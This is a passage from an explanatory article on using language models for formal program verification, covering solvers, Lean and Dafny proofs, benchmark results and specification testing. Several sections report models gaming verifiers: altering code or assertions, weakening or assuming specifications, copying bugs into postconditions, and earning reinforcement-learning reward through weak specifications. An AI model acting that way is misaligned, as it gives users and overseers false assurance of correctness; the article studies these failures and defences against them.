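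Products of variables cause a different problem. In the first loop of Shoham's program, each pass adds x to y1 and subtracts 1 from z1, so the invariant y1 = x·(x − z1) has this preservation condition:

```
y1 = x·(x − z1)  ⇒  y1 + x = x·(x − (z1 − 1))
```

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives x·(x − z1) + x, which is y1 + x, so simple algebra is enough. Inequalities are harder. To derive a·c ≤ b·c from a ≤ b and c ≥ 0, a solver has to multiply the two facts. A long formula contains many facts, and the solver could keep multiplying them forever without finding the product it needs.

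Lists and trees add a third difficulty, because proving a fact about every list usually takes induction. The proof shows that the fact holds for the empty list and that adding an element preserves it. SMT solvers do not normally set up this proof, so the user has to write out the cases.

Real verification conditions often combine these problems. Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 600 conditions in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*. Half come from C code in use, including parts of the Linux kernel, and half from small programs with difficult algorithms or data structures. The average condition has 583 basic terms and about 11 quantifiers, and 118 of the 600 contain non-linear arithmetic.

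A working proof can also fail after an edit that doesn't change the code's meaning. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) describes such failures and reports that irrelevant facts in the formula are one cause. These facts can match triggers and make the solver perform useless substitutions. *Sundance* (2026) cites a change that Dafny's maintainers drew up in 2021 to stop unrelated edits from affecting a proof. Researchers were still measuring the problem in 2026, in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*.

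### Guiding the solver or writing the proof

Dafny and Verus (a similar verifier for Rust) use an SMT solver to decide whether claims about a program hold. The user or a model guides the solver by adding invariants and helper assertions. The solver must prove each helper assertion before using it to prove what follows. A false assertion fails this check, so it cannot make a false claim pass.

Proofs depend heavily on these assertions, even though some look pointless to a human reader. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) reports that Dafny cannot prove that a proper subset A of a set B has fewer elements than B until someone asserts that A − B is empty. When Xu and colleagues deleted the helper assertions and lemmas from a collection of verified programs, the share of conditions that the best automatic strategy could prove fell from about 99% to 62%. People find this work hard too, and in *What Challenges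 Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025), 64.5% of developers reported difficulty designing proof strategies that the verifier accepts.

In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, each verification condition becomes a theorem. The user or a model writes a proof, and the kernel checks every step. Here is the preservation condition for the add-7 program with the invariant x mod 7 = 3, proved in Lean:

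```
theorem preserved (x : Int) (h : x % 7 = 3) : (x + 7) % 7 = 3 := by
  have same : (x + 7) % 7 = x % 7 := by omega
  rw [same]
  exact h
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the name h to the assumption that x leaves remainder 3. The second states a helper fact, that adding 7 does not change the remainder, and proves it with `omega`, Lean's procedure for linear integer arithmetic. The third line uses the helper fact to turn the goal into x % 7 = 3, which the last line proves by citing h. `omega` could prove the whole theorem in one step, but it would still have to construct a proof that the kernel accepts.

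| | Dafny and Verus | Lean, Rocq and Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| What the user or model writes | Invariants, helper assertions and lemmas | A proof of each condition |
| What makes the final decision | An SMT solver | A small kernel |
| What a failure usually looks like | The claim that the solver could not prove, or a timeout | The step that failed and the goal that remains |
| Main weakness | The solver may stall or behave unpredictably | Proofs are long and need expert knowledge |

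Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool combines the two approaches. It sends a goal to SMT solvers and to first-order provers such as Vampire, which ESBMC ibmc also uses. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer tries to rebuild it in Isabelle, where the kernel must check it before the goal is accepted as proved.

### Laurel: finding a missing assertion

*Laurel* (Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez et al., 2024) studied three Dafny projects maintained by engineers at Amazon. Assertions made up 7.9% of the lines and loop invariants only 0.3%, because large proofs consist mostly of lemmas, which rarely contain loops. A model that writes only loop invariants would help little on projects like these.

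One lemma concerns a function that splits text such as "123.456" into "123" and ".456". The proof removes the first digit and applies the lemma to the shorter text. Dafny rejects the proof until someone adds an assertion that the full text equals the first digit followed by the shorter text. Any reader would take this for granted, but the solver needs it stated explicitly. The error message identifies the branch and the postcondition that failed, but barely indicates what is missing. Given only the lemma and this message, GPT-4o proposed unhelpful assertions in the wrong places, and one of them was false.

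The tool Laurel uses the error message and the structure of the code to work out where the assertion should go, and puts a placeholder there for the model to fill. It also searches the project for lemmas with a similar structure and gives the model six of their assertions as examples. Dafny then checks the model's answer, with up to ten attempts per lemma.

For the test, Mugnier and colleagues removed single assertions from finished proofs and kept the cases in which the proof then failed, which gave about 145 tasks:

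| What GPT-4o received | Proofs repaired within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| The lemma | 6.2% |
| The lemma and Dafny's error message | about 15% |
| The lemma with a placeholder | 34.4% |
| The placeholder and the error message | 26.2% |
| The placeholder and six random examples | 51.7% |
| The placeholder and six similar examples | 56.6% |

The error message helped only when the model had to find the location itself. When the placeholder marked the location, the message tended to make the model repeat the failed claim. Examples from the same project helped most, but similar examples beat random ones by about seven tasks in a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

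Some failures came from missing information. One assertion needed the function `inferArith2`, which the lemma did not mention. The model guessed the name `inferArith` from the examples, but no such function exists. A tool could catch such mistakes by searching the project for similar names. Writing a new proof is harder than this test because several assertions may be missing at once. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may need less help.

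### Training on the obligations that fail

A verifier can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from their scores. A pass-or-fail score works badly on hard tasks because, if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model cannot learn which came closest.

Ma and colleagues therefore score the share of proof obligations that an attempt meets. For the array search, these include the postconditions, the safety of each array access and the termination of the loop. They fix the list before the attempt so that a model cannot raise its score by adding trivial obligations, such as the invariant "true". When the task is to restore a deleted proof, they also insert statements from the original proof as hidden assertions, and the verifier tests whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove them.

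A model can also get a program accepted by weakening its specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove, so any accepted proof needs an audit for steps assumed without proof. Ma and colleagues run such an audit on every submission and give its result more weight than the verifier's. A complete, honest proof scores at least 2, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A verified program with an altered specification scores 0 or less, and one that assumes a proof obligation instead of proving it scores −2 or less.

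The model has up to 20 turns per attempt to run the verifier, read the failures and revise its work. When it has to write code as well as a proof, a second model trained only to write proofs rewrites the proof annotations in each submission. The system keeps whichever version scores better.

The main experiments trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. DafnyBench is a collection of Dafny programs. SWE-Proof contains Python programs that model changes to real software projects, and a verifier called Nagini checks them. The table gives the percentage of test programs verified:

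| Task | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Reward from obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code and proof | 66.1 | 71.0 | 93.5 |
| DafnyBench, proof only | 67.4 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| SWE-Proof, code and proof | 56.3 | – | 100 |
| SWE-Proof, proof only | 3.1 | – | 68.8 |

The detailed reward made a large difference when the model had to write both code and proof, but a difference of only 1.5 points when it wrote the proof alone. The model reached 88.7% on the first task without the specialist, so most of the gain did not depend on it. Training the model to imitate finished proofs lowered the score from 66.1% to 53.2%. The mutation training of King and Koutavas, by contrast, helped much smaller models a great deal.

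These percentages somewhat overstate the trained models' performance, because Ma and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the test programs. The training also improved results on Verus, which it had not included. The model's score there rose from 17.2% to 36.6% for code and proof, but only from 9.5% to 13.1% for proofs alone. Claude Opus 4.7, without this training, verified 97.6% of the DafnyBench programs with code and proof, and 95.4% with proofs alone. The specially trained model came close to Claude Opus 4.7 at writing verified code but was well behind at writing proofs alone.

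### Splitting goals and repairing steps

An interactive prover gives a model more information, because it displays the goal that remains after each step. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) shows how its agent uses this information in Rocq. In one condition, an invariant states that every array element before position i fits into a signed 32-bit integer. The agent has to prove the same for the element at position j, where j ≤ i.

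The agent first applied the invariant directly, and Rocq returned the remaining goal j < i. The agent could not prove this, because j might equal i, so it split the proof into two cases. The invariant proves the case j < i. For j = i, a separate assumption already covered the element, but it was stated using a defined name, `is_sint32`. The agent looked up the definition, expanded it and finished with `lia`, Rocq's procedure for linear integer arithmetic. AutoRocq, an earlier agent, found the same two cases but never expanded the definition and used up its budget on other steps.

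ProofCoder keeps the part of a proof that works and replaces only the rest. A version that started again after every error proved 81 conditions from SV-COMP instead of 120, and 24 conditions from Linux library code instead of 48.

With the model gpt-6-sol, ProofCoder proved 60% of each set, at a low cost:

| Conditions | ProofCoder | AutoRocq, same model | ProofCoder's average cost and time per condition |
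|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from SV-COMP | 120 | 94 | $0.08, 4 minutes |
| 80 from Linux | 48 | 38 | $0.18, 7 minutes |

Afonso and colleagues chose the 200 longest SV-COMP conditions, and nobody knows how many of them are true. The 60% is therefore a lower bound on the share that can be proved.

Smaller models can be useful with enough support from other tools. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, tested this on seL4, an operating-system kernel whose original verification took about 20 person-years. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on proofs from the project. At each point in a proof, the model suggests 128 next steps. If a step refers to a lemma that does not exist, a program substitutes lemmas with similar names. Two other tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals, so the search can drop false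 ones. For one theorem about signed overflow, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44% led to duplicate goals, and more than half of the others led to goals with counterexamples. If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries to finish the most promising attempts.

This system proved 77.6% of the test theorems, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. It still proved more than two-thirds of the theorems from parts of seL4 that were absent from the training data. Successful proofs took an average of 139 minutes on a server with six graphics processors, but a few very slow ones raise this average, and 58% took less than ten minutes. Most of the successes were short, and the system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs run to more than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36% of the human-written proof lines in the test. It can take over much of the routine work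 on a project like seL4, but experts would have to write most of the long proofs.

### EasyProver: 597 of 600 conditions

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result on conditions from real code. Its system, EasyProver, uses Anthropic's Fable 5 with no extra training. An agent can delegate a helper lemma or an alternative strategy to other agents, which can delegate in turn. Each works separately and returns a finished lemma, a counterexample or partial findings, so the first agent does not have to read every failed attempt. When a proof is ready, a separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged, reruns Lean and inspects the axioms the proof uses.

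EasyProver proved 588 of the 600 conditions that Xu and colleagues collected and proved nine others false. All 600 came from verified projects and should have been provable, but Xu and colleagues had warned that errors in the tools that produced and translated the conditions might have made some false.

The system can use a lot of computing power, and its hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents in a single run. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so their experiment cannot show how much the agents contributed and how much the model did.

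They also built a harder test from Rust solutions to programming problems, translated into Lean. Additions can overflow and array accesses can fail in the translated programs, so a proof has to show that neither happens and that the answer is right. With 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements and left 943 undecided. It proved 84% of the statements about edge cases but only 31% of those that gave an explicit contract for the program.

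### What the kernel's answer is worth

When an SMT solver returns "unsat", the user has to trust the whole solver, a large program where a bug could produce a wrong answer. Some solvers can output a proof for another program to check, but verifiers such as Dafny normally accept the answer without one. With an interactive prover, the user has to trust the kernel, which is much smaller. A language model may invent a lemma, or `omega` may contain a bug, but a correct kernel will reject any false step that results. Other people can also check the finished proof without repeating the search that produced it. The guarantee covers the theorem as written, given the axioms that the proof uses.

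A stored proof is also less likely to break after unrelated edits, because the kernel does not have to search for it again. An edit to the program itself can still change the theorem, and then someone has to repair the proof.

When a search for a proof fails, the statement may still be true, just as it may be when an SMT solver cannot decide. In January 2026, the best language model that Xu and colleagues tested in Lean proved 3% of the 600 conditions in their benchmark, with eight attempts at each. By October, EasyProver had proved 98% of them, so nearly all of the earlier failures were on true statements.

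## What if the language model also writes the specification?

In most of the systems described so far, a person or a benchmark supplied the specification, and the language model supplied invariants, helper assertions or proofs. A bad invariant wastes time because it makes the proof fail, but with a bad postcondition the proof may succeed without showing that the program does what the user wanted, since the verifier checks the program only against the postcondition.

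An invariant that is too weak fails the sufficiency check because it does not imply the postcondition. The postcondition does not have to imply anything further, so if it is too weak, no later step of the proof fails.

### Four postconditions for a sorting function

Suppose a function should sort a list into ascending order, but a mistake in the code makes it drop repeated values. Given [3, 1, 3], it returns [1, 3] instead of [1, 3, 3]. A language model that sees this code might propose any of four postconditions. The table shows which outputs each one accepts for the input [3, 1, 3]:

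| Postcondition | [ ] | [1, 3], from the faulty code | [1, 3, 3], the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The output is in ascending order | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The output is strictly ascending and has the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| The output is in ascending order and has each value as often as the input does | rejects | rejects | accepts |

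A verifier can prove the faulty function correct against any of the first three specifications. The proof fails only against the last one, and that failure points to the bug.

Specifications can go wrong in several ways:

- A weak specification accepts some wrong outputs. "The output is in ascending order" is weak because an empty list satisfies it.
- A vacuous specification rules out nothing. The postcondition "true" is vacuous, and so is any specification whose precondition no input can meet.
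- An overly strong specification rejects some right outputs, so a correct program can fail.
- An implementation-misled specification describes what faulty code does instead of what the user asked for. The "strictly ascending" postcondition is an example. It is also weak, because it accepts [1, 3], and overly strong, because it rejects [1, 3, 3].

The effects are reversed for preconditions. A precondition that is too strong makes the proof easier, because it excludes inputs that the program should handle. One that is too weak can make the proof of a correct program fail, because it allows inputs that nobody will supply.

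An adequate specification may need several clauses. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, describe a task in which a program must sort only the elements at positions divisible by three. Their specification requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, to leave the other positions unchanged, and to have the elements at the chosen positions in ascending order. If any one of these clauses were missing, a wrong program could pass.

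### Testing a specification on known outputs

One way to test a specification is to check that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones for the same input. The incorrect outputs are essential because the postcondition "true" would pass a test that used only correct outputs.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, apply this test to preconditions as well. They illustrate it with a program that should return the first position of a number k in a sorted array, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent. Four faulty specifications each fail a different kind of test:

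| Fault in the specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| The precondition checks only the array's length | It accepts the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | It rejects the right answer when k = 24 is absent |
| The postcondition requires only that the returned position holds k | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, although the first 20 is at position 1 |

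Their benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The site's official tests provide valid inputs and correct outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break each other's programs. On average, each problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones.

For each test, the evaluator first asks the verifier Verus to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If Verus can't decide, the evaluator turns the specification into ordinary code and runs it. The agents could try their drafts on three sample cases, all of them valid, and had to infer from the problem description what to reject. The table shows the share of problems for which the specification passed every test:

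| Model | Only valid inputs and right outputs | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82% | 78% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 77% | 58% |
| opus4.6 | 59% | 51% |

Among the specifications by gpt5.3-codex that looked right on valid cases, about a quarter accepted something they should have rejected. The model could often solve the problems it had specified wrongly. Of 187 such problems that Agarwal and colleagues looked at, it wrote a correct Python program for 153.

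gpt5.3-codex also judged its own specifications and approved 49 of 191 that had already failed a test. Even a specification that passes all the tests may be wrong on some other input.

### Comparing with a reference

If a prover shows that a specification is equivalent to one written by an expert, the two agree on every input, so the new one is as good as the expert's. However, this requires someone to write the expert specification, and equivalence can be very hard to prove.

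Yang and colleagues spent several person-weeks writing references in Rocq for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. They used test cases for most of the evaluation, but required a Rocq proof that the model's specification accepts each correct output. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote a passing specification for only 28% of the problems.

That figure is a poor measure of the specifications' quality. When Yang and colleagues tried the same proofs of right outputs with their own expert specifications, the best model could complete them for only 30% of the problems. The main obstacle was completing the proofs, and Verus-SpecGym avoids much of this difficulty by running specifications as code.

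### Mutated programs and mutated outputs

When wrong outputs are scarce, a tool can create them. Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed versions, called mutants. A weak specification will accept many of them.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mutation score can mislead. One of its examples is a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier OpenJML accepted a specification that a model wrote for this method, but the postcondition is too weak. It requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "a" could become "Q". The precondition is also too strong, since it excludes valid inputs such as "+".

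An existing mutation score was 36% for this specification, 94% for an exact one and 9% for the vacuous postcondition "true". The exact one scored below 100% because two of the 33 mutants behaved just like the original. The vacuous one scored above zero because OpenJML could not prove a range check in some mutants, and the score counted any failed proof as a detected fault. The score ranks the three correctly, but it doesn't show which clause to change.

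Spec-Harness mutates outputs instead of programs. It replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output, then uses OpenJML to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the pair. If OpenJML can prove neither, the case does not count. Four scores show whether the precondition and the postcondition are each too strong or too weak.

Misu and colleagues applied Spec-Harness to nearly 15,000 specifications that OpenJML had accepted, produced by six language models and two older tools:

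| Finding | Share of accepted specifications |
|---|---|
| No postcondition at all | 22.7% |
| The model had changed the code | 5.6% |
| Accepts at least three-quarters of right outputs and rejects at least three-quarters of wrong ones | 35.6% |

The 35.6% is a rough estimate, because Spec-Harness agreed with two human reviewers about adequacy on 67 of 100 sampled specifications. It is easier to confirm that a postcondition is missing, and more than half of the specifications without one were the original program with no annotations.

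Houdini, the deletion algorithm described earlier, is safe for finding invariants under a fixed specification, but not for writing the specification. It had the highest acceptance rate but produced almost no adequate specifications. On one of the two benchmarks, OpenJML accepted its output for 94% of the methods, but only 2% had adequate postconditions. Houdini deletes only clauses that the verifier refutes, and a verifier never refutes a precondition because it assumes the precondition is true, so contradictory preconditions accumulated. Of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, 91% had a precondition that rejected every valid test input.

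The scores also help agents revise their work. Misu and colleagues gave them to the coding agent Codex, then evaluated the results on different tests. The share of tasks with an adequate, verified specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark, although the share it could verify fell from 86% to 74%. Strong specifications are harder to prove, so a tool judged only by its verification rate can look worse after it improves.

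### Test assertions that Dafny checks without running

Dafny can check a specification using tests that many developers already have. When Dafny verifies a call to a method, it relies only on the method's precondition and postcondition, not its body. An assertion about the result of the call therefore tests the specification.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 110 Dafny programs. One program searches an array for x and should return any position that holds x, or −1 if there is none. Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote two postconditions: if the result is −1, x is absent, and if the result is 0 or more, it is a position that holds x. Dafny proved that the code satisfies both. But they also allow a result of −5, so none of the test assertions passed. Adding the condition that the result is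 at least −1 fixed the problem.

In another attempt, the model's postcondition also required the result to be the first position of x. The code returns the first position, so the proof succeeded, but the written description allows any position. To catch overly strong postconditions like this, Faria and colleagues use negative tests, which Dafny should fail to prove. For the array [3, 2, 1, 3] and x = 3, one such test asserts that the result is 0. If Dafny proves it, the postcondition has ruled out the other valid answer, 3.

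Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed both the proofs and the ordinary tests for 108 of the 110 programs, within eight rounds of repair. Faria and colleagues compared the specifications for all 110 with those written by experts and found 106 equivalent. Of the other four, three had a precondition weaker than the description, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. Negative tests exposed all four, and the model then corrected them.

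The tests rarely decided whether the tool accepted an attempt. Of 165 failed attempts, only seven had a body that verified but a specification that failed its tests. The tool would have accepted those seven without the tests. A failed test assertion doesn't prove that the specification is wrong, because Dafny may only be missing a helper assertion.

These results are much better than those from Spec-Harness. The models were newer than most of those in the Spec-Harness comparison, and they could see the tests and a description of each program. The programs were also correct, so copying a program's behaviour into its specification did not make the specification wrong.

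### When faulty code misleads the model

In practice, people verify programs because they don't know whether the code is correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 1,403 C programs people had written for programming contests. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the written requirement and the code, and wrote a specification for Frama-C to check. They weren't told whether the code was correct.

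A faithful specification should fail on faulty code. To find out why a specification passed or failed, Wang and colleagues ran up to 40 tests on each faulty program and recorded which results the specification accepted. They classified every specification that passed on faulty code as either weak or misled:

| Model | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Misled | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
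| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 36 | 33 |

Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, though by only three for DeepSeek-v4-pro. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human judgement, but people who inspected 50 specifications from each model also found more misled than weak ones for every model.

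The table also shows that an accepted proof can be weak evidence that a program is correct. Before any verification, 64% of the programs were faulty. Among those that passed with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 53% were still faulty, compared with 47% for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 21% for GPT-5.5. These percentages depend on the mix of programs that Wang and colleagues chose. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the quality of the specifications.

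A failed proof was also weak evidence of a fault. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the proof failed for 374 of the 500 correct programs. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that matched the requirement, whichever model wrote it. Many of the other faulty programs failed because the specification had a syntax error or described the wrong behaviour.

Verification rates can even be higher when the model copies the code into the specification. One requirement describes a diamond that starts as a single cell and adds all neighbouring cells at each step. The program computes the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately, as it would have proved a wrong formula copied the same way. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step,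 as the requirement does. This specification is more informative, but proving it takes induction, and Frama-C failed. Overall, 183 correct programs were verified against GPT-5.5's specifications when it was given only the code, and 126 when it was given both.

This creates a problem for the repair methods described earlier. A failed proof is a good reason to change the invariant when the specification is fixed, but if the model may also change the specification, it can make the proof pass by making the specification match the bug. Wang and colleagues had the model derive the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone before giving it the code. This barely changed the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs, which went from 676 to 680 across the three models. Adding rounds of repair, with another model judging when to stop, raised it to 799 out of 2,709. The whole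 gain came from the two weaker models, while GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251, which could be chance.

### Changing the claim to get a proof

Even when a benchmark supplies the claim to be proved, a model that returns a whole annotated program can alter it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFMBench*, asked 15 open-weight models to add annotations to 630 C programs so that Frama-C could prove the assertions already in them. When they compared the answers with the original programs, they found that between 9% and 73% had changed the code or an assertion, depending on the model and the set of programs. Excluding these answers reduced the measured success rate by about a fifth on average.

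One program originally asserted that every element of an array is 0. The model's replacement assertion also allowed the value 1 at position i if i divided by 65,536, rounded down, was more than 250. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so that condition never holds and the two assertions are equivalent here. But Frama-C still proved a different claim from the one in the task, and a similar change elsewhere could hide a bug. Other changes were harmless habits, such as turning a variable into a named constant.

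This kind of failure is easy to prevent. Xu and colleagues compare the structure of the two programs and check that every original assertion is still present. A tool can also prompt the model for annotations only and insert them into the original file, as Quokka does with invariants.

### Training on a verifier's approval

Weak specifications do more damage when training rewards a model for output that passes a verifier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs for specifications from an existing dataset. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

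Part of this gain came from faults in the specifications. Some barely restricted the result, and others already contained the answer in a helper definition. The model learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem, even though Dafny's proofs were correct and the training setup checked that the model had not altered the specification. Tan based this diagnosis on five tasks inspected repeatedly during training, which is enough to show that this happened but not how much of the gain it explains.

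Tan then used another language model to grade a larger set of tasks and removed about half of them as badly specified or too easy. On the remaining tasks, a larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and try again improved from 9.7% to 31.1%. These scores are lower but more likely to reflect real ability, although no sound tool checked the grading.

A model in training has more incentive to take shortcuts when it also writes the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model earned its reward by writing weak specifications, and adds a reward for matching a reference to discourage this. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for vacuous specifications. Otherwise, a vacuous specification that verifies would earn more than a serious attempt that fails, and the model might stop making serious attempts. Filtering out vacuous specifications such as "true" does not catch weak ones such as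 "the output is in ascending order" for a sorting program. Catching those still requires testing the specification against wrong outputs or comparing it with a reference.

### Can people review the specification instead?

A common reply is that a person can read the specification, which is often much shorter than the program and its proof. For the sorting function, a reviewer only has to understand one sentence and can ignore the algorithm, the loop invariants and the helper lemmas. Some human judgement is also unavoidable because, as *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct.

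Reading the specification may not be enough, however, because a missing clause is harder to notice than a wrong one. For example, "the output is in ascending order" looks like a sensible description of sorting, even though it omits the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well people understand postconditions written by language models for Python code, and found that they judged them poorly and were too confident in their judgments.

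Favourable ratings from reviewers are also weak evidence. In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), people trained in Frama-C rated specifications for 14 functions without knowing their source, and scored the SpecSyn tool's about the same as the reference specifications. The two sets may have been equally good, or the reviewers may have overlooked missing clauses. A stricter test would plant faults in the specifications and count how many the reviewers find.

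Some specifications are not short or simple either. For a Dafny method that counts the distinct values in a sorted array, an expert specified the result as the size of the set of values. Claude Opus 4.5 instead defined a recursive function that compares neighbouring elements, much as the code does. Faria and colleagues judged the two specifications equivalent, but a reviewer of the model's version has to check an algorithm, just as they would when reviewing the code. If the code contained a mistake, the specification might contain the same one, and the reviewer might take the agreement between them as reassurance.

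Concrete examples can make the review easier, and Lahiri recommends combining tests with brief questions to the user. If a specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a tool could use a solver to find an output that the specification allows but the program does not return. It might then show the user that the specification allows an empty list for the input [3, 1, 3]. Most people would see the problem without reading any logic.

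This search would not expose the error in the postcondition copied from the faulty sorting function, because that postcondition allows exactly one output for each input, and the program returns it. To notice that a 3 is missing, the user would have to see an input with a repeated value and the output that the specification requires for it.

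## What can still be wrong after the proof has passed?

Even if the specification is right and a verifier has accepted the proof, the program can still fail, because the proof is about a model of the program. That model may leave out integer overflow, failed library calls and other threads' access to the program's memory. If the running code differs from the model, the proof may not apply to it. The verifier may also contain a bug.

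### Integers that wrap around

Suppose a loop starts with x = 3 and repeatedly adds 7 to x. For unbounded integers, the invariant x mod 7 = 3 proves the assertion that x never equals 700. But an unsigned 32-bit variable can hold at most 2³² − 1 = 4,294,967,295. If an addition exceeds this maximum, the computer subtracts 2³² from the result.

After 613,566,756 additions, x is at the maximum. The next addition gives 4,294,967,302, which wraps around to 6. The invariant is now false, because 6 mod 7 is 6.

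Since 2³² leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, each wraparound lowers the remainder of x by 4, or raises it by 3 if it was below 4:

| Wraparounds so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x mod 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The number 700 is a multiple of 7, so x first reaches it after the sixth wraparound. The number of additions, n, follows from this equation:

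```
3 + 7n = 700 + 6 · 4,294,967,296
    7n = 25,769,804,473
     n = 3,681,400,639
```

At a billion additions per second, the assertion fails in under four seconds. A different invariant would not help, because the assertion itself is false.

A bit-precise check finds the problem by giving the solver variables of the same width as the program's. This is the preservation query for the invariant with 32-bit arithmetic:

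```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (= (bvurem x #x00000007) #x00000003))
(assert (not (= (bvurem (bvadd x #x00000007) #x00000007)
                #x00000003)))
(check-sat)
```

Here `bvadd` is addition with wraparound and `bvurem` is the unsigned remainder. The query is satisfiable, and its only solution is x = 4,294,967,295, which the real program reaches.

This precision makes the solver's work harder. A common method, bit-blasting, turns each bit into a true-or-false variable and each operation into a circuit. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes a chain of 32 small adders, while multiplying them can involve 1,024 pairs of bits. Dantas and colleagues explain that ESBMC's designers chose to encode programs in richer SMT theories because the resulting formulas are smaller and easier to solve. An advantage of fixed-width arithmetic is that it has finitely many cases, so a solver can in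 principle decide any formula without quantifiers, even one with products of variables, although it may take far too long.

Another option is to keep the proof over unbounded integers and prove separately that nothing overflows. For the add-7 loop, this means proving that x is at most 4,294,967,288 before every addition, which fails for the loop as written. If the loop stopped after 1,000 passes, x would never exceed 7,003, so the check would succeed and the original proof would hold for the 32-bit program too.

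Benchmark scores can hide this issue. Pirzada and colleagues report a score of 431 out of 499 for VeriBMC, which excludes the 21 programs with unavoidable overflow but includes 14 that ESBMC could verify only with unbounded integers. Six of these are in the Code2Inv suite, where VeriBMC's perfect score of 133 would otherwise be 127. Pirzada and colleagues included the 14 for a fair comparison, since they say all the competing tools assume unbounded integers.

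It is less clear what the other 417 results establish. The description of the experiments implies that ESBMC verified them with fixed-width integers, but the discussion of limitations says that the pipeline uses unbounded arithmetic and that the evaluation does not check for overflow. ESBMC supports bit-precise checking, so rerunning the checks in that mode could settle the question.

### Assumptions about libraries, hardware and inputs

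Most programs call libraries, read files or control devices, and the verifier cannot examine the code behind these operations. Somebody has to describe how they behave, often by writing a stub. Li and colleagues, who built AutoExe, note that symbolic executors usually need a precise specification of every external operation, and that writing these by hand takes too much effort for large programs. A language model can write the specifications faster, but a solver cannot check them against a library or device whose code it does not have.

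A plausible stub can still be wrong. If a stub for `strdup` always returned a valid pointer, a verifier could prove that AutoExe's example server never stores a null key. The proof would hold for the stub but not for the server, because the real `strdup` can return null.

Contradictory assumptions are worse because they make every claim provable. For example, one clause of a stub might require a temperature reading to be at most 100, while another, written for different units, requires it to be at least 200. No reading meets both clauses, so the solver cannot find a counterexample to any claim, even 1 = 2.

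A developer can test for this by asking the verifier to prove 1 = 2 from the assumptions. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. The faulty `strdup` stub would pass this test because it is false but not contradictory. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the stub with the real function's documentation or behaviour.

### Loops that never end

The three conditions for an adequate invariant guarantee only partial correctness, so they can all pass for a loop that runs forever. Suppose a mistake deletes the body of the loop that moves x into y, which starts with x = n and y = 0:

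```
while x > 0:
    do nothing
```

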